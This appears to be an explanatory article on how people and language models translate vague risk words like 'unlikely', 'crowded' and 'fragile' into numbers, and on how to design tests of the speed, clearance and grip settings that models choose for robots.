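People don't treat "very unlikely" as the mirror image of "very likely". In *Never Say "Not"*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed answers from 223 people who had read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and estimated the probabilities they were meant to convey. Among people who saw no numerical guide, the best estimates averaged 81% for "very likely" and 35% for "very unlikely", rather than the 19% that would mirror it. Answers for "very unlikely" also varied more, even after the researchers allowed for the greater room for variation near the middle of a scale.

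The wording of the sentences may be part of the problem. One sentence called it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and Smithson and colleagues suspected that such double negatives had confused some readers. But Smithson and colleagues found a similar pattern when people translated the phrases without any sentence around them, so double negatives can't be the whole explanation.

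In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found that positive words such as "likely" generally lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, the opposite of what Smithson and colleagues found. The quiz data fit Reagan and colleagues' finding better, since "highly unlikely" averaged 9.2%, far from the 35% above. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 12.4 points for "highly unlikely" and 10.9 for "highly likely", but slightly smaller for "improbable" than for "probable". Negative wording probably causes much more difficulty in a complicated sentence than in a short phrase on its own, where it probably causes little.

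Testers can check a model with pairs of sentences that describe the same situation, such as "the patient is very likely to step back" and "the patient is very unlikely to stay put". If the model reads "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than "very likely", as the climate readers did, it will infer an 81% chance of a step back from the first sentence but only 65% from the second, and will probably leave less room. Negative wording can therefore make a robot leave too little room when the sentence negates the safe outcome, or too much when it negates the harm, as in "very unlikely to step back".

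### Base rate and severity

People give the same word a higher number when it describes a more common event. This is called the base-rate effect, because an event's base rate is how often it happens in general. Wallsten and Budescu report an example among US weather forecasters, whose official rules for rain forecasts reserve the word "chance" for probabilities of 30% to 50%. When a medical statement described a "chance" that an ankle twisted at soccer was sprained, the forecasters read the word as 39% on average. When it described a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot, they read the word as 18%, despite having used the fixed definition at work for years.

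The effect is stronger for some words than for others. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, which describes the forecaster experiment and a second one with students, reports a strong effect for neutral words such as "possible" and for words that express a higher probability or frequency, such as "usually".

It can be reasonable for a listener to interpret a vague word using background knowledge. "A slip is possible" plausibly implies a higher probability on an icy ramp than on carpet. In a robot, though, this may count the same information twice. If the robot's cameras have already counted the people in the corridor, and the model also assigns "likely" a higher probability because corridors are busy at visiting time, the safety margin increases twice for the same crowd.

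The effect of severity is harder to isolate. In an experiment by Weber and Hilton, described in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people read a doctor's statement that a patient had, for example, a "slight chance" of warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. On average, they gave higher numbers for more serious conditions. But serious illnesses are also rarer, and a lower base rate reduces estimates while severity raises them. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton's own paper, attributes the shifts to both base rate and severity, and reports other strong context effects that neither explains. A later study of cancer patients, which Wallsten and Budescu cite as a contrast, found similar readings whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death.

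If a model has a severity effect, it will count severity twice. In the hospital example, the best clearance for an 8% chance was 0.6 m, which already took account of how bad a fall would be. If the model reads "unlikely" as 16% because a fall is serious, and then weighs the seriousness again when it chooses the distance, it arrives at 0.7 m. The extra 0.1 m is cautious, but it could leave the robot stuck in a narrow corridor.

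The number people give an expression can also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. When people judged 24 French expressions about a child's chances in a test, they gave higher numbers if the expression described passing than if it described failing. A model with the same bias would assign a higher probability to "likely to get through safely" than to "likely to hit the trolley", and so might take too much risk in both cases.

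Stating a number doesn't fully remove these effects. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked how certain the events felt. The answers still changed with the context. A model might likewise choose a different clearance for an 8% chance of a bump in a hospital than in a warehouse, even if the possible harm were the same.

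### Pointing toward or away from an event

Two phrases can mean the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (2003) divide verbal probabilities into positive phrases, such as "probable" and "possible", and negative ones, such as "not certain" and "doubtful". Positive phrases direct attention to the chance that the event will happen, and negative ones to the chance that it won't. This property, called directionality, is related to the size of the probability but separate from it. In an earlier experiment, people favoured a medical treatment with "some possibility" of success over one whose success was "quite uncertain", even though they judged the two phrases to mean the same probability.

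The choice of phrase can also affect trust in the speaker. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* recommends describing low probabilities with positive phrases because negative ones can make scientists seem to agree less and have weaker evidence.

Testers who ask a model only for probabilities would miss directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening or to it not happening. "There's some possibility of a collision" and "a collision is quite uncertain" might both yield 30%, even though the model leaves more clearance after the first. Testers would need to ask for the probability and the clearance in separate requests. If the probabilities match and the clearances don't, the phrase has influenced the action through something other than the stated probability.

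People also tend to link "possible" with the largest outcomes in a range and "certain" with the smallest, as Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) explain in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*. If a trolley swings out by anything from 0.2 m to 1 m, people would tend to call a 1 m swing "possible" and a 0.2 m swing "certain". If a model treats "it's certain to swing 0.2 m" as the expected swing and sets the clearance to match, the robot will be too close on almost every pass.

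### Adverbs as multipliers

Degree modifiers show a different regularity. In early work that Hersh and Caramazza describe, people rated adjectives from unfavourable to favourable, and adding "very" or "extremely" pushed a rating away from neutral, toward whichever end it was already on. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, looked for a law behind such shifts, and *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959) gave the resulting model its name:

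distance of the phrase from neutral = adverb's multiplier × distance of the adjective from neutral

In an invented example, "busy" lies 1 unit from neutral on a scale of crowding and "packed" lies 3 units from it. "Slightly" multiplies that distance by 0.4 and "extremely" multiplies it by 1.5. "Slightly busy" is then at 0.4 and "extremely busy" at 1.5, while "slightly packed" is at 1.2 and "extremely packed" at 4.5. Changing "slightly" to "extremely" therefore adds 1.1 units with the mild adjective and 3.3 with the strong one.

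A clearance has no obvious neutral point, and choosing a different one can change the order of the results. Suppose the robot keeps 0.30 m in a corridor with no description and 0.60 m in a "crowded" one. The model could multiply the whole 0.60 m, or only the 0.30 m that "crowded" added. The multipliers are again invented, with "very" at 1.25.

| Phrase | Multiplying the whole clearance (m) | Multiplying only the addition (m) |
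|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Slightly crowded" | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| "Crowded" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Very crowded" | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| "Extremely crowded" | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In the middle column, the robot passes closer to people when it is warned that the corridor is slightly crowded than when it gets no warning. The margins would look perfectly ordered in a test with only the three adverbs and the bare adjective, so testers should also include the situation with no description.

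Multiplication works badly for probabilities because the result can exceed 100%. "Likely" at 72.6%, for example, would become 109% when multiplied by 1.5. Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule avoids this by shrinking the distance to the end of the scale. For changes in probability, *How Much More Probable is "Much More Probable"?* (2013) found that the difference between the old and new probabilities was a better guide to the right phrase than their ratio. A rise from 2% to 6% and one from 30% to 90% both triple the chance, but the first adds 4 points and the second 60, so people would tend to describe them differently.

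Judging changes in risk by their difference rather than their ratio is a worrying habit for a model to copy when hazards are rare and serious. If the chance of a fall rises from 0.1% to 1%, a person thinking in differences might call it "slightly more likely", although the expected harm is ten times as large. A model with the same habit would respond to "slightly" by increasing the safety margin only a little.

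### "Crowded", "fragile" and "careful"

None of the surveys above asked people for a clearance, a speed or a force, so applying their results to "crowded", "fragile" or "careful" is an argument by analogy. Wallsten and Budescu distinguish precise events from vague ones. "The temperature at noon will be above 75°F" describes a precise event, even if its probability is uncertain, while "Noon will be warm" describes a vague one, because people who have read the thermometer can still disagree about whether it happened. "Crowded" is vague in the same way, and "the corridor will probably be crowded" adds a vague probability to a vague event.

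The closest human data come from Wark's questions about words of amount. Of the people who answered, 28% said no numerical range suited "few", 40% said so of "many" and 47% of "considerable". Those who accepted a range for "many" most often chose 10 to 1,000. By contrast, numbers were rejected for every probability phrase in only one of the 303 questionnaires. Wark asked about the words of amount without any context, and a sentence about a particular corridor would surely narrow the answers. Still, people's clearances for "crowded" are likely to vary more than their percentages for "unlikely", which would make it harder to judge a model's clearances against people's.

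### Human averages as the standard

This much disagreement could be a fault in how people use language or a legitimate part of what the words mean. Kent saw it as a fault, since the board members had signed a joint judgement without sharing a meaning for it, and he tried to assign each phrase a range of odds. He called opponents of this idea "poets". One of them replied that artificial definitions give language a false precision, and Kent conceded that many readers would ignore the definitions.

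Wallsten and Budescu side with the poets on the meaning of the words, though they do so with measurements. They model a phrase by a membership function, which gives every probability a score from 0 (the phrase doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). An invented speaker might score 10% at 0.8 for "unlikely", 20% at 1, 30% at 0.6 and 40% at 0.2. One way to reduce this to a single number is to average the probabilities, weighted by their scores:

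(0.8 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 40) ÷ (0.8 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 54 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 21%

Someone asked what number they meant by a probability word may answer 20% or 21%, but also accept 30% as a fair use of the word. Researchers have measured how well individuals think different numbers fit a word, and used the results to predict other judgements by the same people, including how much they would bid for a lottery described in words. This is good evidence that the vagueness is real and not just careless answering. The board's disagreement was still a problem, because its members differed by 60 points about the same event without knowing it.

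A robot needs a single clearance, even when people read the same words as a range of risks. Wallsten and Budescu wrote that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". The average human reading is the obvious choice for setting that clearance. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were steady enough to serve as agreed definitions, except for "possible". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) support this view in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They built a vocabulary from people's own readings and found that it communicated better than the one in the IPCC's reports.

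Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, are more sceptical of using words at all. In their experiment with 1,202 people, numerical ranges conveyed the intended probability better than words did, and adding words to the ranges gave no further benefit. On this view, asking the speaker for a number is better than relying on an improved average interpretation of their words.

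Averages work best when people's answers for a word form a single cluster. For "possible", the average can fall between two common meanings and match neither. An answer of 60% is the median for "realistic possibility" but is at the low edge of the middle 80% of answers for "likely". The spread of answers also differs between phrases, so a fixed allowance of, say, 10 points either way would be too strict for "realistic possibility" and too loose for "about even". Comparing the model with the whole spread of human answers avoids these problems.

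The average also leaves out the consequences of being wrong. The middle 80% of readings of "unlikely" run from 5% to 30%. In the hospital example with a patient at risk, the best clearance is 0.5 m at 5%, 0.7 m at the median of 20%, and 0.8 m at 30%. A designer who worries more about falls than delays has reason to choose 0.8 m, even though the implied probability would then count as too high in a test of calibration to people.

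The average also depends on who is surveyed. Policy officers in Wark's survey consistently gave lower numbers than analysts, and Kucharski's participants chose to take an online quiz and were mostly well-educated native speakers of English. More importantly, these surveys ask people how they read a phrase, but the robot's safety margin should depend on what the speaker meant. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies in which listeners placed phrases closer to 50% than the speakers had intended. A standard based on listeners would therefore overstate the danger when a speaker says "a bump is unlikely", which adds some clearance, and understate it when a speaker says "a bump is likely". In the second case, a model that matched the standard perfectly would leave too little room.

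## Choosing the words and asking for the number

A tester can compare a model's safety margins with people's only if both answer the same question about the same quantity. The tester therefore chooses the quantity first, then the words that describe the risk and the form of the question.

### The quantity and the cautious direction

When a robot passes one person in an otherwise empty corridor, caution clearly means keeping more distance and driving more slowly. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk past a robot and rate their comfort from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 4.12 at a distance of 0.5 m to 6.65 at 1.1 m. In a second experiment, comfort generally fell as the robot drove faster.

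In a crowd, a robot may have no room to keep more distance. If people stand in a square grid at 0.78 people per square metre, the centres of neighbouring people are 1/√0.78 = 1.13 m apart. If each person is 0.5 m wide, the gap between them is 0.63 m, which leaves a robot 0.6 m wide about 1.5 cm on either side. A model can't respond to "packed" with a larger clearance unless the robot stops or people move.

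Recordings of real crowds show a similar reduction in spacing. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) compared the room people left around a robot with the room they left around each other. Around robots travelling at about 1.5 m/s, people left an extra 0.23 m in close passes in the sparsest crowds and 0.05 m in the densest. Around a slower robot, the extra room was 0.10, 0.06 and then 0.08 m as crowds grew denser, so it did not decline steadily. The recordings covered different robots in different places, so speed and crowding may not explain all of the difference.

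Speed is the better main quantity to ask for when the description involves a crowd. In simulations for *Behavior of a Person-Following Robot in Pedestrian Environments*, the robot's average speed halved, from 1.44 to 0.72 m/s, as the density rose from zero to 0.75 people per square metre. Some of that drop may come from blocked paths rather than caution, but a model can always set a lower speed limit.

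Testers should still record the clearance, because whether the robot can stop in time depends on both clearance and speed. Take the robot from the first section, which needs 0.25 s to react and brakes at 1 m/s². In a quiet corridor, the model sets a clearance of 0.60 m ahead and a speed of 0.8 m/s. The robot needs 0.52 m to stop, which leaves 0.08 m to spare. In a packed corridor, the model sets 0.30 m and 0.4 m/s. The robot then needs 0.18 m to stop, which leaves 0.12 m. A test that scored only clearance would count the packed-corridor setting as a failure because the clearance halved, even though the robot has more room left after braking.

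People still choose to keep a larger distance when there is some room. In the street trials of *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (2022), with up to 0.6 people per square metre, automatic controllers left roughly 0.5 m between the robot and pedestrians, and the robot stayed further away when a user helped to steer. The prompt should therefore specify the corridor's width and whether the robot may wait, so that the tester knows beforehand whether a larger clearance is possible.

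A grip has to be firm enough to hold an object without breaking it. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, point out that the right force depends on mass, elasticity and friction, which a robot seldom knows in advance. Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026), in *SAFE*, tried a weak and a strong fixed grip in 46 lifts each. The weak grip lifted every eggshell but failed with every soap bottle, while the strong grip lifted most of the soap bottles but broke every eggshell. The weak grip succeeded in 71.7% of lifts and the strong grip in 60.9%, compared with 91.3% for a controller that adjusted the force when it detected slipping or cracking.

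Suppose a cup slips below 1.0 N and cracks above 3.0 N. If the model gives 2.5 N for "sturdy", 1.5 N for "delicate" and 0.8 N for "fragile", the force decreases as expected, but the cup slips at 0.8 N. The test needs two rules: a word that implies greater fragility must not raise the force, and no word may lower it below 1.0 N. Human grip is a guide to a reasonable margin above that minimum. According to *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*, people hold objects with 10% to 20% more force than the minimum, which would be 1.1 to 1.2 N for this cup.

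### A ladder whose order people have confirmed

The tester can take an ordered set of verbal probabilities from existing surveys. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces median human answers for phrases including "highly unlikely" (5%), "unlikely" (20%), "about even" (50%), "likely" (70%) and "highly likely" (90%). These five work well because their medians are at least 15 points apart. Adding "probable" would weaken the set because its median is also 70%, so the order in which a model ranked "probable" and "likely" would be uninformative.

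Pooled values need more care. The human benchmark in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* combines means from some studies, midpoints of ranges from others, and ratings rescaled from a seven-point scale into one average. This benchmark is good enough for choosing words whose values are far apart, but less so for judging whether a model is off by 3 points.

No comparable survey exists for "crowded" or "fragile", so the tester has to run one. With five adjectives, thirty people could say which word in each of the ten pairs describes the fuller corridor. The tester could then keep two neighbouring words only if at least 27 people put them in the same order. Tabach skipped this step for the ladder of ten degree modifiers, and only three of the ten appear in the grammar book lists that inspired it. When a model's answers break the order of an untested ladder, the order itself may be wrong.

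Antonyms provide a further check. "The patient is likely to step back" should produce more caution than "the patient is unlikely to step back", and a model that reacts the same way to any mention of stepping back will fail. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%. In the benchmark that Petridis and colleagues used, people's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%. The averages of the 19 models they tested add up to about 96%, which is closer to being consistent but further from people's answers.

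The ladder also needs prompts with no risk word. A plain instruction such as "Drive to the pharmacy" shows the model's default number. Without that baseline, a tester can't tell whether "slightly" changed the number, a gap that Tabach acknowledges. A prompt with a neutral adjective, such as "the corridor is tiled", shows whether any extra description changes the number.

Testers can check the software with an exact instruction, such as "keep 0.70 m from people". All ten of Tabach's prompts of this kind produced the requested value. If a request for 0.70 m produces 0.55 m, the error didn't come from interpreting a vague word, and the tester should find its cause before testing vague words.

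### Ways to ask

The form of the question determines how much of a word's meaning the answer can reveal. The resource requirements below are for one pass through five words in one situation, with six candidate values wherever the model judges how well a value fits.

| Format | What it reveals | Calls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | A value the robot could use | 5 | How vague the word is |
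| Low, best and high values | A usable value and its acceptable limits | 5 | How well the values in between fit |
| Rating the fit of each value | The shape of the word's meaning | 30 | Which value to act on |
| Comparing the fit of two values | The same shape, often more sharply | 75 | Which value to act on |
| Choosing between two situations | The order of the words | 20 | The size of the margin |
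| A tool call | The number the machine receives | 5 | How the model arrived at it |

Asking for one number costs the least and gives answers that are easiest to compare with surveys. But the model must give one value even when several would do, so an answer of 0.6 m for "crowded" could mean exactly 0.6 m or anything from 0.4 to 1 m.

Asking for **a range** makes that difference visible. If the model gives 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 m, a cautious designer can use 1.0 m. For a speed limit, the cautious choice is the lowest value. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz asked people about 18 probability expressions using single numbers, acceptable ranges and a reverse task from numbers to words, and found the results highly consistent across all three methods. Models may be less consistent. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue that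 the usual ways of asking models about uncertainty fail on ambiguous questions, among others. They also ask the model how uncertain the probability itself is. A tester can check a stated range by asking for a single number 20 times and counting how many answers fall inside it.

Asking for **degree of fit** produces a membership function, a curve showing how well each value fits the word. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, showed people two spinners with different chances and asked which one a phrase described better, and by how much. The curves differed widely between people but were stable for each person.

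A small example shows how comparisons become a curve. A model compares three clearances for "crowded" and divides one point between the two in each pair. It gives 0.6 m a share of 0.8 against 0.3 m and 0.7 against 0.9 m, and it gives 0.9 m a share of 0.6 against 0.3 m. Doubling each share and subtracting 1 turns it into a lead: 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with the opposite sign for the loser. Each clearance's score is its average lead, counting zero for the comparison with itself:

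- 0.3 m: (0 − 0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 3 = −0.27
- 0.6 m: (0.6 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.33
- 0.9 m: (0.2 − 0.4 + 0) ÷ 3 = −0.07

Rescaling the scores linearly so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives 0, 1 and 0.33. The 0 means that 0.3 m fits worst of the three, though it may still fit to some degree.

Rating n values directly takes n judgements per word, while comparing them in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2. In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) had 20 people use both methods to test whether the extra work was worthwhile. The methods were equally reliable and usually gave curves of the same shape, but direct rating made the phrases look vaguer in 52 of 100 cases and less vague in 11. When people also ranked the spinners showing the values from best to worst fit, the paired comparisons matched the rankings slightly better (average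 correlation 0.88, against 0.82 for direct rating). For a model, direct rating is probably enough for a first look, and paired comparisons can be kept for words whose exact limits matter.

The curves can also show differences that a single number hides. Of the 40 curves for "possible" in that experiment, 22 had a single peak, 6 rose, 3 fell and 9 followed no clear pattern. Rapoport and colleagues considered it meaningless to average curves from different people, and the same caution applies to averaging curves from different models.

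**A choice between two situations** has the model decide, for example, whether the robot should go slower in a "busy" corridor or a "crowded" one. The answer involves no units or round numbers, so this is the cleanest test of how the model ranks the descriptions. Each pair should appear in both orders, in case the model favours the first option.

Asking for the number through a tool call is closest to real use, because software carries out the model's answer. But the model may not make the call. In one of Tabach's conditions, where the quantity to be increased already stood at 89%, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 121 of 300 runs at temperature zero, all of them with strong modifiers. Testers should count such runs as a separate outcome, because leaving them out would remove most of the evidence about strong words.

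### Traps in the prompt

Some models read a scale backwards, so Petridis and colleagues stated in their prompt that a higher number always means more likely. Models could make the same mistake when asked to rate "caution from 1 to 10". It is safer to ask for a speed in metres per second, and to include one question with an obvious answer to check for the mistake.

A prompt should specify the quantity as well as its unit, such as "the distance between the nearest edges, in metres" or "the force from each finger, in newtons". In the experiment by Neggers and colleagues, a passing distance of 80 cm between the centres of the robot and the person left only about 36 cm between their edges. *Exp-Force* adds up the forces from both fingers, so its 1 N corresponds to 0.5 N in a formula that counts each finger separately.

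Models tend to answer with round numbers, and the prompt can strengthen this tendency. In what Tabach calls a preliminary observation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to give round values when the prompt included starting values such as 10% or 25%, and less round ones when it included values such as 18% or 32%. If a model answers 0.5 metres for both "crowded" and "packed", asking for centimetres in some rewordings and metres in others would show whether it treats the words alike or gives 0.5 because it is a convenient number.

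Examples in the prompt can shift the answer much more. In *Exp-Force*, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro estimated grip forces from pictures of objects, without any risk words. Their average errors were between 1.14 and 1.86 N without examples, and between 0.43 and 0.56 N when the prompt included six or seven similar objects with measured forces. Examples of random objects helped less. Once the prompt included relevant examples, removing the description of the gripper raised the average error by at most 0.034 N, which suggests that the models relied mostly on the example values.

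This is useful in a working robot, but it makes a test of how models interpret words unreliable. If the prompt includes "for instance, 0.5 m" to show the format, an answer of 0.5 m for "crowded" may repeat the example. Limits can have the same effect. Models given no examples in *Exp-Force* stayed near the gripper's preset minimum of 0.25 N for light, fragile objects. Testers can show the format with a blank field instead of a number, and try different limits if the prompt has to state any. Stronger models have come out since *Exp-Force* and Tabach's study, and they may be less sensitive to these details.

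The machine may not act on the number the model writes. A model could write "I'll keep 0.8 m away" but send 0.5 in the tool call, or the software could then convert the units wrongly. The tester should log the written answer, the tool call and the value that reaches the controller. Asking for the written answer in the same conversation could influence the tool call, so some runs should request only the action.

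### A design with 2,000 calls

A full test for the hospital robot could use five words, four situations, five rewordings and 20 repeats, or 5 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 calls for one model. The output is the speed limit, with clearance recorded alongside it. Every call starts a new conversation because earlier answers can affect later ones, as they do in people. In a study by Neggers and colleagues, participants gave an average comfort rating of 6.19 when the distances grew from trial to trial, but 5.64 when the same distances shrank.

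| Factor | Choices | Comparison it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Empty", "quiet", "busy", "crowded", "packed" | Does the speed limit fall, or at least not rise, as the word gets stronger? |
| Situation | Staff or patients, in a corridor 2 m or 4 m wide | Does the response to a word change with the hazard or the space? |
| Rewording | Five ways to phrase the same message | Does harmless wording change the number? |
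| Repeat | 20 runs of each prompt | How much does the answer vary by chance? |

The situations combine two kinds of people with two widths, so the tester can separate the effect of the people from the effect of the width. Each word appears in 400 calls, but these are not 400 independent pieces of evidence about the word, because the 20 repeats of each prompt share the same phrasing. If the phrasing "heads up, it's crowded" happens to produce low speeds, running it another thousand times will measure the effect of the phrasing more precisely but won't remove it.

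The size of the problem depends on how much the answers vary between rewordings and between runs. Suppose that, for one word in one situation, the averages for different rewordings have a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s, and repeated runs of one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the word's average, is

√(0.10²/5 + 0.05²/100) ≈ 0.045 m/s.

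Treating all 100 answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.011 m/s, a quarter of the correct figure. Doubling the repeats to 40 would barely help, because it reduces only the part of the error that comes from variation between runs. Ten rewordings with ten repeats each would use the same number of calls and reduce the standard error to 0.032 m/s. The 20 repeats are worth keeping only if the tester also wants a good estimate of the variation between runs.

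Using the same five rewordings for every word makes the comparison between words more precise. Within each rewording, the tester subtracts the average speed for "packed" from the average for "crowded", which cancels any effect of the rewording that is the same for both words. This gives five differences per situation. If the two words had the same effect, all five differences would still have the same sign about 6% of the time, so five rewordings are close to the minimum for a claim about a single situation.

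Other fields handle grouped data in the same way. *SAFE* contains 1,499 half-second recordings from only 252 grasps, so Wang and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole grasps instead of single recordings. A tester can resample whole rewordings with all their repeats, although five rewordings will give only a rough estimate. Tabach warns that the 30 runs for each word are not independent, so the study's significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

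The controls add 500 calls to the 2,000. Prompts without a risk word need as many calls as one risk word, which is 400. Answers to the exact-number prompts should hardly vary, so five repeats for each situation and rewording are enough, which takes another 100. People can take the same test with only 20 questions, one for each of the five words in each of the four situations. If each person sees one of the five rewordings, the tester can also check whether rewordings that change a model's answers change people's answers too.

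## Testing whether one word keeps one meaning

The numerical meaning of a risk word can differ between two runs of one model, between two models, or between models and people, and each kind of difference needs its own measure.

- **Spread within a prompt:** the standard deviation of one model's answers when the tester repeats an identical prompt.
- **Spread between models:** the standard deviation of different models' average answers to that prompt.
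- **Mean gap from people:** the model's average minus the human average, which the tester can then average over words or models.

In an invented example, people put "unlikely" at 20% on average, and three models each answer four times.

| Model | Answers (%) | Average | Spread within the prompt | Gap from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 0 | +10 |
| B | 10, 20, 20, 30 | 20 | 8.2 | 0 |
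| C | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The spread between models is 10 points. The least consistent model matches people best, while the two perfectly consistent ones each differ from people by 10 points, in opposite directions. The three gaps average to zero, so a pooled curve would make the models look perfectly calibrated to people. If the signs are ignored, the average gap is 6.7 points. Testers should report both averages, because the signed one shows any bias the models share and the unsigned one shows how far a typical model is from people.

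Nearly all the measurements below concern verbal probabilities, not words like "crowded", and stronger models than the ones tested have come out since.

### Eleven expressions and 19 models

Petridis and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, on 19 models ranging from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model rated 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", ten times each. The researchers presented one expression per prompt, without a surrounding sentence, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. They left the temperature at each provider's default, as most users do.

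On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The agreement on those three is weak evidence, though, because the prompt defined 0 as "definitely NOT happen", 50 as "a coin flip" and 100 as "definitely happen". A model could place all three by matching them to these definitions.

"Possible" varied most between models, and its average of about 51 was furthest from its human benchmark of 37. But the pooled human table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* puts "possible" at 46, which would reduce the gap from about 14 points to about 5.

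For all four antonym pairs, including "likely" and "unlikely", the models' values add up to a number closer to 100 than people's do. The last column below shows half the difference between the models' sum and people's sum, which is the average amount by which models rated each word in the pair higher than people did.

| Pair | Models' sum | People's sum | Average upward shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
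| Impossible / certain | 99.9 | 98 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | 95.7 | 93 | 1.4 |
| Improbable / probable | 91.3 | 84 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely / likely | 95.7 | 85 | 5.4 |

The models' sums are higher because models tend to give both words in a pair higher numbers than people do. Petridis and colleagues found this upward shift for both negative and positive words, and it was too consistent across the 19 models to be likely due to chance. The shift was about 2.1 points larger for negative words, but the evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.067 on another), and half the models showed a difference of 0.9 points or less.

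### Asking for an explanation

Petridis and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that also asked for a reason of three or four sentences. Most models' answers then varied less from run to run, but answers differed more between models, and the upward shift remained. Qwen-14B's and Llama-3-8B's answers for "possible" and "probable" moved further from people's.

Reasoning may not have caused the steadier answers. The prompt listed the number before the reason, so a model that filled in the fields in order wrote its number before explaining it. The stricter format alone may have reduced the variation.

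For some models, the explanation prompt caused new errors. GPT-5.4 nano usually placed "impossible" near zero without an explanation. With one, its answers were sometimes near zero, sometimes 50, and at least once 90, after it read the scale backwards. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt's text. An average can hide such failures. If nine answers for "impossible" are 0 and one is 90, the average of 9 looks like a small error, but one robot in ten would treat an impossible event as almost certain. Testers should count reversed scales and misread tasks separately.

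Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent, but only on "possible". Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining the word brought out its different meanings, which would make the extra variation a reasonable response to an ambiguous word. They didn't test whether the answers formed two clusters.

### The round trip

In a round trip, a model turns a number into a word and then, asked separately, turns the word back into a number. This matters when one model writes a warning and another copy of it reads the warning. If a hospital's monitoring system estimates a 43% chance that a patient will step back and writes "about even", the copy controlling a robot may turn that back into 50%, a round-trip error of 7 percentage points.

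Some error is unavoidable if a model uses only a few different numbers. Suppose it can return k values, spaced as well as possible. They divide the scale from 0 to 100 into k equal sections, each 100/k wide, with one value in the middle of each. An input can be anywhere from 0 to half a section away from the nearest value, so on average it is a quarter of a section away:

smallest average error = (100/k) ÷ 4 = 25/k

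With four values, the sections are 25 points wide and the average error is at least 6.25. With one value, the minimum is 25, the same error as a model that always answers 50. A useful model should therefore have an average error well below 25 and close to 25/k, where k is the number of values.

Petridis and colleagues drew 30 random numbers and sent each through the round trip five times, which gave 150 trials per model. The table shows five of the 19 models.

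| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Floor, 25/k | Average error | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 2.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 2.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | 4.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | 13.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 25.63 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest error of all 19 models. Llama-3-8B had the highest, slightly above the expected error of a program that always answered 50. Llama's 12 values would have allowed an average error of about 2, so a shortage of values doesn't explain its high error. GPT-5.4 came closer than GPT-5.5 to the lowest error its values allowed, but it returned fewer values, so its total error was slightly higher.

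Four models had errors between 26.3 and 27.7, just above the baseline of 25, which is the average error from always answering 50 if the inputs are evenly spread. With only 30 random inputs, that average would typically differ from 25 by about 2.6 points, so these four models may not have done worse than always answering 50 on the numbers they received.

Shuffling a model's answers among the inputs is a better test of whether the model used the input at all. If the shuffled pairs often have errors as low as the original ones, the answers carry no detectable information about the inputs. Mistral-7B failed this test, since about 10% of shuffles had errors at least as low as the original. Only 0.9% did for Llama-3-8B, so its answers probably contained some information, even though they were too scattered to be more accurate than always answering 50.

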